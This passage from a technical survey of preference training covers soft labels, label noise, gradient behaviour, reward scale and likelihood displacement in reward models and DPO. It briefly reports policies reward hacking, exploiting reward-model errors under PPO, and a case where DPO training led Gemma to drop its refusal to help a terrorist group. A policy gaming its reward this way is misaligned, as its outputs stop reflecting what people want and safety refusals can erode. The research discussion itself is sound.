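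Another reply is to correct labels cautiously, by down-weighting a suspect label instead of reversing it. If the label is a real dissenting vote, down-weighting loses information, but reversing counts it as a vote for the other side. PLC-DPO's tie state is meant for unclear pairs, and on MultiPref its average weight rose with human disagreement, as intended, from 0.081 on unanimous pairs to 0.090 on divided ones and 0.100 where most annotators saw a tie. However, a difference of one or two percentage points will not protect many minority votes. Cho and colleagues also found that the flip weight predicts disagreement with an independent reward model. If that model learned from majority preferences too, this is weak evidence that the overruled labels were mistakes.

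Knowing who gave each label seems to offer better protection, because an annotator's convictions show up consistently across labels while mistakes are scattered. RE-PO uses annotator identities, but like RGPO it assumes one true preference for each pair, so it treats unusual tastes as errors. Suppose an annotator who loves chemistry judges only pairs on which 90% of other people prefer the shorter answer, and picks the shorter answer 10% of the time. If the model has learned the majority's view, the annotator's estimated reliability, eta, falls to 0. RE-PO then treats each of this person's votes as a vote for the majority, which is worse than giving them less weight. On MultiPref, RE-PO estimated high reliability for most annotators and low reliability for a tail of them. To tell which annotators in that tail are careless and which have unusual tastes, a developer would have to fit separate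 preferences for different groups or people before estimating anyone's error rate.

RW-DPO's theoretical guarantees require a version of this condition, that the initial DPO fit already points in the right direction. Random flips allow this if the features are spread evenly. Flips that follow a pattern in the responses can violate the condition even when they are a minority, because they pull the initial fit towards the flipped labels and later corrections stay near that fit. Labels that reflect a real minority view follow this kind of pattern. The likelihood also can't be used to tell which side is mistaken, since trusting every label and trusting the reverse of every label fit equally well, and only the penalty and the starting point favour trusting the labels as given.

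A developer can get evidence about the flip rate that the likelihood cannot provide by showing annotators some of their own earlier pairs again, with the responses in a different order. If they repeat their choice 68% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the flip rate is at most 20%, and lower if some of the changes reflect genuine wavering. This check misses errors that people would repeat, such as a misread instruction, so it helps to also ask a few annotators for their reasons. Flags from RW-DPO or RE-PO can help the developer choose which pairs to send back. A label that the annotator stands by and can explain should keep its full weight.

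## How the gradients shape a reward model

The gradient multiplier gives the strength of the push on a margin, but an optimiser can only change parameters, and a reward model uses the same parameters to score every response. By the chain rule, a gradient step on one comparison moves the parameters along

multiplier × (gradient of score(A) − gradient of score(B))

The bracket is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it depends on the two responses and the current model. The label affects only the multiplier, which is t − sigmoid(d) for the soft-target loss. Softening the carpet label from 1 to 0.6 can therefore shorten or reverse the step, but can't otherwise change its direction.

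### How one comparison moves other scores

Let h be the hidden state, the list of numbers that a reward model's linear layer turns into a score. For the weights of this layer, the bracket is simply h(A) − h(B). A step of size eta on the carpet question then changes the margin between two other responses, C and D, by

eta × multiplier × (h(A) − h(B)) · (h(C) − h(D))

The dot product at the end is positive when the two pairs differ in similar ways and zero when their differences are unrelated.

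Suppose the hidden state records only concision and correctness. A and B answer the carpet question and are equally correct, but A is one unit more concise. C and D answer a question about rust, and C is one unit more concise and one unit more correct. The dot product of the two differences is 1, so each training step on the carpet question changes both margins by the same amount. At a carpet margin of zero, the multiplier is 0.5 for a hard label and 0.1 for a target of 0.6, so softening the carpet label makes both margins grow a fifth as fast. If the model already gives A an 80% chance of being preferred, training toward the target of 0.6 lowers both margins.

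This formula is exact when training updates only the linear layer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that reward models with such a layer generalise mainly through their hidden states. In their tests, these models performed better on paraphrased and translated responses than DPO's implicit rewards did.

The length of the bracketed term matters as well as its direction. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient for the linear layer has size exactly |multiplier| × the distance between h(A) and h(B). For the rest of the network, the distance gives an upper bound on the gradient's size. Two nearly identical responses therefore produce a small step even when the model's ranking is badly wrong. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs, which may differ by a single logical error, had the closest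 hidden states and the smallest gradients.

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each comparison's loss by the running average distance divided by that pair's distance. This factor weights the loss as a confidence weight would, but it doesn't measure confidence, and it doesn't change the best margin for each target. With models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, NormBT raised accuracy on the reasoning pairs by more than 5% in the best cases. But two responses can also have similar hidden states because they are equally good. A hard label on such a pair is nearly random, and NormBT amplifies its effect. A soft target near one half avoids this, because its gradient multiplier is close to zero when the margin is close to zero.

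### Reward scale

Soft labels usually give a reward model smaller margins than hard labels do, because the loss on a soft label is lowest when the margin equals the label's log-odds, while the loss on a hard label keeps falling as the margin grows. Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores.

In best-of-n selection, a language model generates n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which response is kept, but soft targets can change it because they shrink some margins more than others. Suppose 60% of people prefer a friendly opening, 60% prefer a numbered list and 95% prefer a correct answer, and the training pairs each differ in one of these features. With soft targets, the three features are worth 0.41, 0.41 and 2.94, so a correct answer with neither of the other features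 beats a wrong one with both, by 2.94 to 0.82. With majority labels, the response with the feature is labeled the winner in every pair. After 1,000 gradient steps of size 0.1 on each feature, all three are worth about 4.6, and the wrong answer wins by 9.2 to 4.6.

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, even rescaling all the rewards changes the best policy. That policy is proportional to reference(y) × e^(reward(y) / beta), so multiplying all rewards by c has the same effect as dividing beta by c. With beta at 0.1, halving a reward gap of 1.39 between two responses reduces its effect on their odds from a factor of about a million to about a thousand. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a policy without the penalty can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors. Larger reward gaps at the same beta bring the policy closer to the unpenalized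 case.

Two common practices offset a change in the scale of the rewards. Developers often normalise the rewards before training the policy, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that they often adjust beta during training to keep the KL divergence near a chosen value. A developer who does neither should lower beta when switching from hard to soft labels. Otherwise, a comparison of the two kinds of label will mix the effect of the labels with that of a stronger KL penalty.

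In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a weaker penalty for moving away from the original policy led to higher rewards and more drift. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and found that the penalty acted like early stopping. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty's strength, although the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings. If it holds generally, a smaller reward scale, which makes the penalty relatively stronger, changes how far the policy moves but not how good it is at a given distance.

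The scale of the rewards also affects how quickly a policy improves. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. This variance measures the spread of rewards across the responses that the policy is likely to produce. Halving every reward divides the variance by four, which raises the lower bound on the time by a factor of about 1.6.

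They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with six reward models, after normalising the rewards to a common scale. One of the six ranked every pair correctly but gave similar scores to the responses the policy was likely to produce, and it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Six models is a small sample, but the result fits the theory. Normalisation corrects the average scale but leaves the relative sizes of the gaps unchanged. If a policy's responses to a prompt are all about equally popular, an accurate soft-label model will give them nearly equal rewards, and the policy will learn little from that prompt.

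### Which pairs receive the softening

A developer who softens labels by 0.04 on average can spread that amount evenly or concentrate it on doubtful pairs. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, tested whether this choice matters. They trained 60 reward models from DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model, using five training objectives, four kinds of label and three random seeds. Each model was trained for one pass over 99,926 comparisons.

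One kind of label was hard. The other three had the same average softening within each data source:

- Intact targets stayed on the pairs for which the researchers had computed them.
- Uniform targets gave every pair from a source the average target for that source.
- Reassigned targets were the intact values, shuffled among the pairs from the same source.

The table shows how much of the hard-label model's average absolute margin each version kept on 22,561 new pairs. The objectives were the plain Bradley-Terry loss; NormBT; BSR, which penalises the squared average reward in a batch; APLOT, which uses adaptive margins; and DARM, which adds a loss for telling the real prompt from altered ones.

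| Objective | Uniform | Intact | Reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.829 | 0.896 | 0.818 |
| NormBT | 0.867 | 0.921 | 0.858 |
| BSR | 0.842 | 0.926 | 0.831 |
| APLOT | 0.860 | 0.894 | 0.827 |
| DARM | 0.778 | 0.911 | 0.832 |

Intact targets retained the largest margins under every objective, and accuracy always stayed within one percentage point of the hard-label model's. If the shrinkage only rescaled the rewards, the shrinkage under Bradley-Terry would affect reinforcement learning in the same way as raising beta by 12% for intact targets and 22% for reassigned ones.

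Part of the paper's explanation uses Jensen's inequality. Let m = 1 − t be the softening on a pair, so that the best margin is log((1 − m) / m). This function is convex for m below one half, so the average of the best margins is at least the best margin for the average softening. For example, softenings of 0.01 and 0.07 have best margins of 4.60 and 2.59, which average 3.59. Giving both pairs the average softening of 0.04 lowers the best margin to 3.18. For a given average softening, uniform targets therefore give the smallest average best margin.

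But that can't explain the main result, because reassigned targets have exactly the same best margins as intact ones. The models were also far from these margins. The hard-label Bradley-Terry models had an average absolute margin of about 1.5 on new pairs, less than half the best margin for the average soft target.

The shared parameters offer a better explanation. Lin and colleagues show that swapping targets at fixed parameters changes the average gradient step by the average of

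(new target − old target) × gradient of the margin

Reshuffling the targets among pairs from the same source can matter because margin gradients vary between pairs, and the intact targets were related to that variation. The researchers computed the targets with a classifier that used DeBERTa's own hidden states, so pairs whose labels contradicted the usual pattern tended to get more softening.

Suppose one feature predicts the recorded winner on 75% of pairs, and the model learns one margin for that feature. With hard labels, the best margin is log 3, or 1.10. Softening every label by 0.04 lowers the average target to 0.73 and the margin to 0.99, and shuffled targets have the same effect on average. If intact targets instead soften labels by 0.035 on pairs that follow the pattern and 0.055 on pairs that contradict it, the average target is 0.7375 and the margin is 1.03. Intact targets then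 retain 94% of the hard-label margin, while uniformly softened and shuffled targets retain about 91%. In most of the table, intact targets are likewise ahead and the other two are close together.

Models with larger margins did not clearly make better predictions. When Lin and colleagues divided each model's margins by a constant fitted on separate pairs, the Bradley-Terry models all had log losses between 0.513 and 0.515. Target placement therefore seems to have mainly changed the scale of the margins.

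The researchers also measured how much a score changed when they edited a response, such as by lengthening it or adding agreement with the user. Uniform targets reduced this sensitivity more than intact targets did under the Bradley-Terry loss and APLOT, but less under NormBT. The gap between APLOT and NormBT was well outside the noise, so a developer can't assume that a smoothing scheme will have the same effect under another objective.

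A model with smaller margins tends to react less to edits anyway, so Lin and colleagues also compared each soft-label model with a hard-label model scaled down to match its margins. APLOT with uniform targets was clearly less sensitive than its scaled counterpart, but none of the Bradley-Terry versions was.

All the soft targets lay between 0.905 and 0.995, and none came from human votes. Real vote shares can be as low as one half, so they would shrink margins much more, and they may be less closely related to the model's own features. The study also did not train a policy on any of the reward models.

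### Soft and majority labels from several annotators

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses real votes from human annotators in three datasets (MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3). In a fourth, PersonalLLM, the votes come from ten reward models. The researchers counted ties as half a vote for each side, dropped evenly split pairs, and trained Llama models on either the vote share or the majority's choice.

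The table shows eight of these comparisons, with the soft-label result first in each cell. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the recorded outcome, so lower is better. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences.

| Training data and model size | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% / 58.6% | 0.264 / 0.310 | 0.248 / 0.288 |
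| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7% / 75.9% | 0.209 / 0.194 | 0.236 / 0.295 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% / 69.0% | 0.203 / 0.244 | 0.234 / 0.275 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% / 73.5% | 0.204 / 0.198 | 0.241 / 0.241 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% / 85.1% | 0.130 / 0.141 | 0.248 / 0.235 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% / 64.8% | 0.222 / 0.252 | 0.276 / 0.291 |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4% / 77.7% | 0.169 / 0.178 | 0.267 / 0.285 |
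| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% / 68.6% | 0.239 / 0.270 | 0.262 / 0.310 |

Soft labels gave higher accuracy in five of the eight comparisons, and on MultiPref the better choice depended on the size of the model. Soft labels improved Brier scores more consistently. But a model that predicts 50% every time has a Brier score of 0.25, and several models in the table did worse. Some of the advantage of soft labels therefore comes from making poor models less confident rather than better at predicting preferences. The paper gives no error bars for these results.

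The researchers then used reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and scored the results with a 13-billion-parameter reward model. In best-of-n selection, with n up to 64, soft and majority labels did about equally well. Under PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), the score of the policy trained with majority labels soon fell, while the policy trained with soft labels maintained its score better.

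The researchers attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which the policy exploited errors in the reward model. Reward scale could account for much of the difference. They show that the majority-label model had larger margins, and the PPO runs used a KL coefficient of 0.02. Unless the software normalised the rewards, the KL penalty was weaker relative to the rewards with majority labels, and the policy would have moved further in the same number of steps. Scale has no effect on best-of-n selection, where the two kinds of label performed about equally. A majority-label run with a higher KL coefficient would show whether soft labels do more than slow the policy down.

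### What a single score cannot express

A reward model with one score per response can represent disagreement only as a small margin between scores. Suppose two plain answers are equally good, and a third is full of jokes that half of people love and half hate. Annotators split evenly on every comparison, so all three answers get the same score. A developer can't tell from the scores which answer would annoy half the users.

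A natural extension predicts two numbers for each response, a mean r and a spread s. Each person's utility for the response is then a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and

P(A beats B) = Phi((r(A) − r(B)) / sqrt(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Phi is the cumulative normal distribution. The idea goes back to Louis Thurstone in the 1920s.

Comparisons alone can't determine these numbers, just as they can't determine a prompt's noise scale, because multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive constant leaves every probability unchanged. The carpet vote of three to two fits a lead of 0.36 with a spread of 1 for each response, but also a lead of 3.6 with spreads of 10. The constant can differ between prompts, because people only compare responses to the same prompt. With one pair per prompt, swapping the two spreads also leaves the probability unchanged,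 so the vote can't show which response divides opinion.

When the researchers trained such a model on votes alone, it performed about as well as the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Its predicted means and spreads were strongly correlated, so predicting the spread added little.

Their solution is to add labels for single responses. They choose two thresholds, tau1 and tau2, with tau1 the lower, and label whether each response's utility exceeds each one. This amounts to grading it bad, normal or good. Let q1 and q2 be the probabilities of exceeding the thresholds, and let z1 and z2 be the corresponding normal quantiles, so that Phi(z1) = q1 and Phi(z2) = q2. Then

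z1 = (r − tau1) / s

z2 = (r − tau2) / s

These are two equations with two unknowns, and subtracting one from the other gives

s = (tau2 − tau1) / (z1 − z2)

r = tau1 + s × z1

With thresholds of −1 and 1, if 84% of people put a response above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the upper one, then z1 is about 1 and z2 is 0, which gives a mean of 1 and a spread of 2. If the first figure is 97.7% instead, z1 is 2, and the spread falls to 1 with the same mean. A single threshold would not be enough to determine both the mean and the spread, because 84% above −1 also fits a mean of 0 with a spread of 1.

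On MultiPref with the 3-billion-parameter model, adding these anchor labels raised the mean-and-spread model's RewardBench accuracy from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on the labels' source. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from a better estimate of the spread. The labels came from either a strong reward model, which scores 93.1% on RewardBench, or a DeepSeek judge, so the new model may simply have learned from a better teacher. The experiments did not include a single-score model trained with the same labels, which would have separated the two effects.

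The anchor labels also don't quite match the theory, which treats them as draws from the same distribution of human utilities as the votes. In the experiments, one automated score per response determined both labels. Variation in such labels reflects how hard the automated score is to predict, which may not match how much people disagree.

A developer who knows the spread can rank responses by a low quantile instead of the mean, such as r − 0.67 × s for the 25th percentile. The two example responses both have a mean of 1, but this rule scores the one with a spread of 2 at −0.35 and the one with a spread of 1 at 0.33. In best-of-n selection, lower quantiles led to better scores from the judge. The rule also penalizes responses that some people love, so it is better suited to an assistant that must be acceptable to everyone than to one for creative writing.

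*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses similar labels with its distribution over ratings. Training on comparisons alone pushes the winner's rating towards the top of the scale and the loser's towards the bottom, whatever their absolute quality. The paper therefore adds good, normal and bad labels that confine each response's rating to part of the scale. Adding them raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points and lowered it on RewardBench by 0.2 to 2.4 points. The labels seem to help the ratings reflect absolute quality more than they help the model rank pairs.

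### Several reward models instead of one

Another way to represent disagreement is to give each viewpoint its own reward model. Halpern and colleagues call an ensemble of reward models pairwise calibrated when the models split on every pair in the same proportion as people do. For the carpet question, a model with weight 0.6 that prefers A and a model with weight 0.4 that prefers B together match the vote.

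An ensemble can also represent preference cycles, which a single score cannot. If three models rank responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority vote places A above B, B above C and C above A, each by two to one.

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known vote shares, but an approximately calibrated one can be small. Halpern and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/e models are enough for an average squared error of e. This is because, if a developer could draw k people at random and copy each person's preferences into a model, the sampled share would have a variance of at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, the typical error would be at most ten percentage points.

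In practice, they add one model at a time. The first fits the vote shares. Each later model fits the residual, which is the vote share minus the weighted share of the existing models that prefer the first response. On the carpet question, if the first model prefers A, the residual is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The squared loss, averaged over both orders of the responses, is lowest when the new model gives A a probability of one half plus the residual, which is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Training therefore pushes the new model towards B. The researchers then refit all the weights.

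They built ensembles of eight models from Llama-3-8B for each of four datasets. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single model that always sides with the majority. They compared only how each model orders the responses, reasoning that this order largely determines what a policy learns. The single model therefore counts as predicting 100% and has a squared error of 0.16 on a 60–40 pair. That makes it easy to beat at predicting votes, since a single Bradley-Terry model with a margin of 0.41 has no error on that pair. An ensemble lets a developer train a different policy on each reward model, then show users a range of answers or let them choose the policy that suits them, but every additional reward model and policy requires another round of training.

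The individual models in the ensemble need not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose voters split evenly between a short and a long answer on each of two questions. Half of them may want short answers to both questions and the other half long answers to both. Or everyone may want a short answer to one question and a long answer to the other, with half wanting the short answer to the first question and half to the second. An ensemble built for either population matches the votes perfectly. Telling the two populations apart would require records of who cast each vote, and Halpern and colleagues designed their method for data without those records.

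## How the gradients shape a fine-tuned language model

In DPO, the scores are log-probability ratios, so every push on a margin changes what the language model is likely to write. A gradient step on one comparison moves the parameters along

beta × multiplier × (gradient of log policy(A) − gradient of log policy(B))

Training leaves the reference model fixed, so it does not appear in the bracket, but it affects the multiplier through the margin d. At the start of training, d is usually 0 for every comparison, even when the model is far more likely to write one response than the other.

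### Five multipliers for one comparison

The table compares the multipliers of five losses when 80% of people prefer A, so t = 0.8. For the hard, weighted and scaled losses and rDPO, the label marks A as the winner. The weighted loss has a weight of 2t − 1 = 0.6, the scaled loss has the same factor inside the sigmoid, and rDPO's flip rate is set to 0.2.

| Loss | d = −2 | d = 0 | d = 1.39 | d = 4 |
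|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Soft target, t = 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Weight of 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Margin scaled by 0.6 (GDPO) | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| rDPO, epsilon = 0.2 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

The soft, weighted and scaled losses start with the same gradient, but only the soft loss's gradient later changes sign. If the model moves in the wrong direction, the soft loss corrects it fastest. The rDPO gradient multiplier levels off at 1/3.

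The rDPO row gives the multiplier for a single label for A. If the assumed flip rate is 20%, and 80% of a pair's labels are for A and the rest for B, the average rDPO multiplier is 1 − sigmoid(d). This is the value in the hard-label row, so rDPO treats an 80% majority the same way the hard-label loss treats unanimous labels.

### What a target asks of the policy

Dividing the best margin by beta gives the gap between the two log-ratios, a − b. For t = 0.8 and beta = 0.1, it is 13.9 nats. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so it multiplies a probability by 2.7.)

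The effect of this change on each token depends on the length of the responses, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If both responses have 300 tokens and the change is spread evenly, each token of A becomes 2.3% more likely and each token of B about 2.3% less likely. With 10 tokens each, the same even spread doubles the probability of each token of A and halves that of each token of B. In a one-word answer, the whole change falls on that word. If the reference model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability and 80% of people prefer "yes", the best policy gives "no" a probability of about one in a million.

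That outcome is optimal under the KL-penalised objective at this beta, but it may surprise a developer who expected a soft target to preserve some variety. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the policy reproduces the 80–20 split only at beta = 1. When a dataset mixes one-word answers with essays, no single beta changes both by a similar amount per token. Length-normalised losses such as SimPO avoid this by averaging the log-probability over tokens, but they need a much larger beta to target the same total change.

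Beta also multiplies the gradient. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent at several values of beta and one learning rate. The initial gradient was proportional to beta to within about 2%. The final KL divergence was 0.54 nats per token with beta at 0.01 and peaked at 0.83 with beta at 0.002. At the smallest values the policy barely moved, even though a smaller beta should let it move further.

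Kruzhilov explains this with a tolerance tau, below which a gradient is too weak to matter. The hard-label gradient with respect to a − b starts at beta / 2, so training never gets going if beta is below 2 × tau. The same argument extends to soft targets, whose gradient starts at beta × (t − 0.5):

smallest useful beta = tau / (t − 0.5)

With the fitted tau of about 0.0006, the beta below which training has no effect is 0.0012 for a hard label, 0.002 for a target of 0.8 and 0.006 for a target of 0.6. Softening the labels therefore widens the range of small betas at which training has no effect, and as beta falls, pairs with targets near 0.5 are the first to stop contributing. Common values of beta such as 0.1 are far above these limits, and Adam-type optimisers hide part of the effect. Still, a developer who softens the labels and lowers beta at the same time may need a higher learning rate.

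Kruzhilov's remedy is to rescale the loss so that its initial gradient does not depend on beta, while its optimum stays the same. Khorasani and colleagues separate two other roles of beta. They use a fixed beta to convert log-ratios into rewards and a second coefficient to control how large a lead a strong preference requires. Kruzhilov also warns against comparing loss values between runs with different betas, because the loss depends only on the product of beta and a − b. Two runs can have nearly identical loss curves even though one policy has moved several times as far from the reference as the other.

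### Why the preferred response can lose probability

A gap of 13.9 nats doesn't determine how probable either response becomes. A's log-probability could rise by 13.9 nats while B's stays the same, or A's could fall by 5 while B's falls by 18.9. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability.

Preference training commonly lowers the likelihood of preferred responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-likelihoods of preferred and rejected test responses both fell after DPO. In models that handle images and text, *ACPO* (2026) found that the implicit reward of preferred responses rose at first but declined markedly after step 1,000.

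Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive when this happens. Write gA and gB for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. After a small step with learning rate eta on one comparison, the log-probabilities change by

change for A = eta × beta × multiplier × (gA · gA − gA · gB)

change for B = eta × beta × multiplier × (gA · gB − gB · gB)

The first bracket is negative when the dot product gA · gB exceeds the squared length of gA. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the gradient of B to be longer than that of A. While the multiplier is positive, the difference between the two changes is never negative, so the margin grows even when both responses become less likely.

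The carpet answers fit this pattern. A lists three steps, and B lists the same steps with the chemistry added. If we simplify by treating gB as gA plus the gradient of the chemistry sentences, the shared part cancels, and the change for A is proportional to minus the overlap between gA and the chemistry gradient. If making the chemistry less likely also makes talk of stains and detergent less likely, A loses probability even though it was the preferred answer.

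Jian and colleagues tracked both brackets while training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The preferred response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, and its bracket went from positive to negative, as the formula predicts. The rejected response's log-probability fell throughout.

Shared parameters are essential here. If every response had its own adjustable logit, the bracket for A would be 1 − policy(A) + policy(B), which is always positive. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove a related result, that a response gains probability when its true average win rate exceeds the rate the model predicts and loses probability when the model overestimates it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) has a similar theorem and connects it to displacement. These theorems give the direction in which the data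 push a response, but in a real network the updates from other responses can outweigh that push.

Jian and colleagues argue that the lost probability flows mainly to whatever output was already most likely. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" and trained on five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the most likely answer, which gained probability anyway. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls this concentration "squeezing" and adds that the probability of responses that start out unlikely can drop especially severely.

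Where training moves probability can matter for safety. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a case in which Gemma-2B-it at first refused to help a terrorist organisation infiltrate a government agency, but complied after DPO training moved probability away from refusals.

The likelihood of the preferred response should sometimes fall, though. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy lowers the probability of any response whose reward is below beta × log Z, a kind of average reward over everything the reference model might write. If both carpet answers are worse than the model's usual advice, both should become less likely. A fall is therefore only a warning sign, and a developer still has to look at what the model writes instead.

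### Whether softening or weighting helps

The multiplier scales both changes equally. As long as it stays positive, a soft target or a weight can only change how far the process goes, and cannot turn a step that lowers A into one that raises it.

If gA has length 1, gB has length 2 and their overlap is 1.6, A's log-probability falls by a third of a nat for every nat the gap grows. The table shows the result at beta = 0.1 for the same losses as in the first table, assuming these gradients stay constant and training takes 1,000 steps of size 0.1 on the margin.

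| Loss | Final margin | Change in A's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 4.6 | −15 |
| Soft target | 1.4 | −5 |
| Weight of 0.6 | 4.0 | −13 |
| Margin scaled by 0.6 | 5.9 | −20 |
| rDPO | 34.5 | −115 |

The soft target limits the damage by limiting the margin, while weighting mostly delays the damage. If training overshoots the target, the soft multiplier turns negative and A regains some of its probability. Real gradients change during training, as they did in the Qwen experiment, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism. Jian and colleagues trained with hard labels, so the case for soft targets here rests more on algebra than on measurement.

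Weighting labels by the policy's own margins can make things worse. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* notes that giving less weight to labels the model contradicts makes the margins larger at each refit, so it standardises the margins before computing the weights.

A soft target also doesn't determine how large the two probabilities are, because the optimum fixes only their ratio. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with beta = 1, a target of 10/11 and reference probabilities of 2% for A and 1% for B. The optimum requires A to be 20 times as likely as B. Probabilities of 40% and 2% satisfy this, but so do 0.1% and 0.005%. (The paper misprints the last figure as 0.0002, or 0.02%.)

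More comparisons per prompt could determine a unique policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO loss has a unique optimal policy when the data give preference probabilities for all pairs among K responses. The comparisons fix the K − 1 differences between the responses' log-probabilities, and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 fixes their overall level. A dataset with one pair per prompt falls far short of this condition because the number of possible responses is enormous.

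Asadi and colleagues instead add a penalty that keeps the sum of the two log-probabilities near its reference value. If the sum stays exactly at that value, a gap of 13.9 nats becomes a gain of 6.9 for A and a loss of 6.9 for B. This may be impossible for short answers, since a response with a reference probability of 10% can gain at most 2.3 nats. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) seeks a remedy by replacing the KL divergence in DPO's KL penalty with other measures of distance.

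The simplest remedy is to add the negative log-likelihood of the preferred response to the DPO loss. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) included this method as a baseline in four training set-ups. Its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score was lower than plain DPO's in three set-ups (for example, 19.1% against 22.5%) and higher in one (46.0% against 44.2%). Keeping the probability of preferred responses high does not by itself make a better assistant, particularly if the model can already write better responses.

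### Smoothing that follows the model's confidence

Fixed soft targets require an estimate of t for every pair. In *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, Huang and colleagues propose confidence-aware label smoothing (CALS), which estimates the smoothing during training from hard labels alone.

The method groups comparisons by how far the model's prediction is from one half. For each group, it tracks alpha, the share of recorded labels that contradict the model's favourite. If the model predicts about 80% on a group of pairs and 30% of their labels disagree, alpha is 0.3. The recorded winner then gets a target of 1 − alpha:

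gradient multiplier = 1 − alpha − sigmoid(d)

Here d is again the recorded winner's margin. The model has already computed every prediction this needs, so the extra cost is negligible.

Predictions start at one half, where about half the labels disagree. An alpha near 0.5 would make the multiplier almost zero and stall training, so CALS starts from a preset alpha and updates it gradually. Huang and colleagues found it helpful to update the groups near one half more slowly, since most comparisons fall there early in training.

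Their equilibrium analysis shows a cost. Let q, above one half, be the true probability that people prefer A. At equilibrium, a fraction 1 − q of the labels disagree with the model, so alpha is 1 − q. A wins with probability q and then has a target of q, and loses with probability 1 − q and then has a target of 1 − q. The model's prediction settles at the average:

q² + (1 − q)² = 1 − 2q + 2q²

CALS trains the model to predict the probability that two randomly chosen annotators agree, q² + (1 − q)². For q = 0.8 this target is 0.68, which gives a margin of 0.75 instead of 1.39 and, at beta = 0.1, a gap of 7.5 nats instead of 13.9. A 60–40 preference shrinks to 52–48. This happens because CALS softens the label twice, as cDPO does.

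Huang and colleagues accept this bias in exchange for steadier gradients. They look for the alpha that brings the gradient from one label closest to the expected gradient. Under squared error, the best alpha is 2q(1 − q), or 0.32 for q = 0.8. If only an exact match counts, the best alpha is the smaller of q and 1 − q, or 0.2 for the same q, which CALS estimates. In simulated logistic regressions with known probabilities, the exact-match rule had a lower average test loss than either no smoothing or the squared-error rule, but the squared-error rule varied less between runs.

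The language-model experiments with CALS trained Zephyr-7B and Starchat2-15B on UltraFeedback and Orca data. GPT-4 and the reward model ArmoRM both preferred CALS responses more often than those from DPO with fixed smoothing. The result held for three initial settings on Zephyr, but the paper reports the win rates only as charts. The comparison also doesn't show whether following the model's confidence matters, because CALS may have done better just by smoothing more. If a model disagrees with 30% of the labels, CALS applies an average smoothing of 0.3, probably more than any of the fixed baselines used. A run with fixed smoothing at that average would settle the question.

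### Dynamic labels in POWER-DL

Rashidinejad and Tian worry instead that a few unlucky labels can spoil a good model. When one response's reward is higher by 1, people still prefer the other 27% of the time. If a dataset contains only one comparison of an excellent response and that response happens to lose, DPO will lower its probability. Their method changes the label during training so that the gradient vanishes on pairs with little data.

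They derive it for a simple model with a separate parameter for each response. Let q be the observed share of wins for A, and T the target that training currently uses, which starts at q. Each step does two things:

- The margin d moves by (learning rate × coverage) × (T − sigmoid(d)), where coverage is the share of the dataset that compares this pair.
- The target T moves by gamma × (sigmoid(d) − T), towards the model's own prediction.

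Training moves the model and the target toward each other. On a well-covered pair, the model moves faster than the target and ends close to q. If the pair is rarely compared, the target shifts toward the model before the model has moved far, so the model stays near its starting point.

The outcome follows from the two rules, because every movement of T comes with a proportional movement of d in the other direction. With rho = learning rate × coverage / gamma, the margin settles where

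d = starting margin + rho × (q − sigmoid(d))

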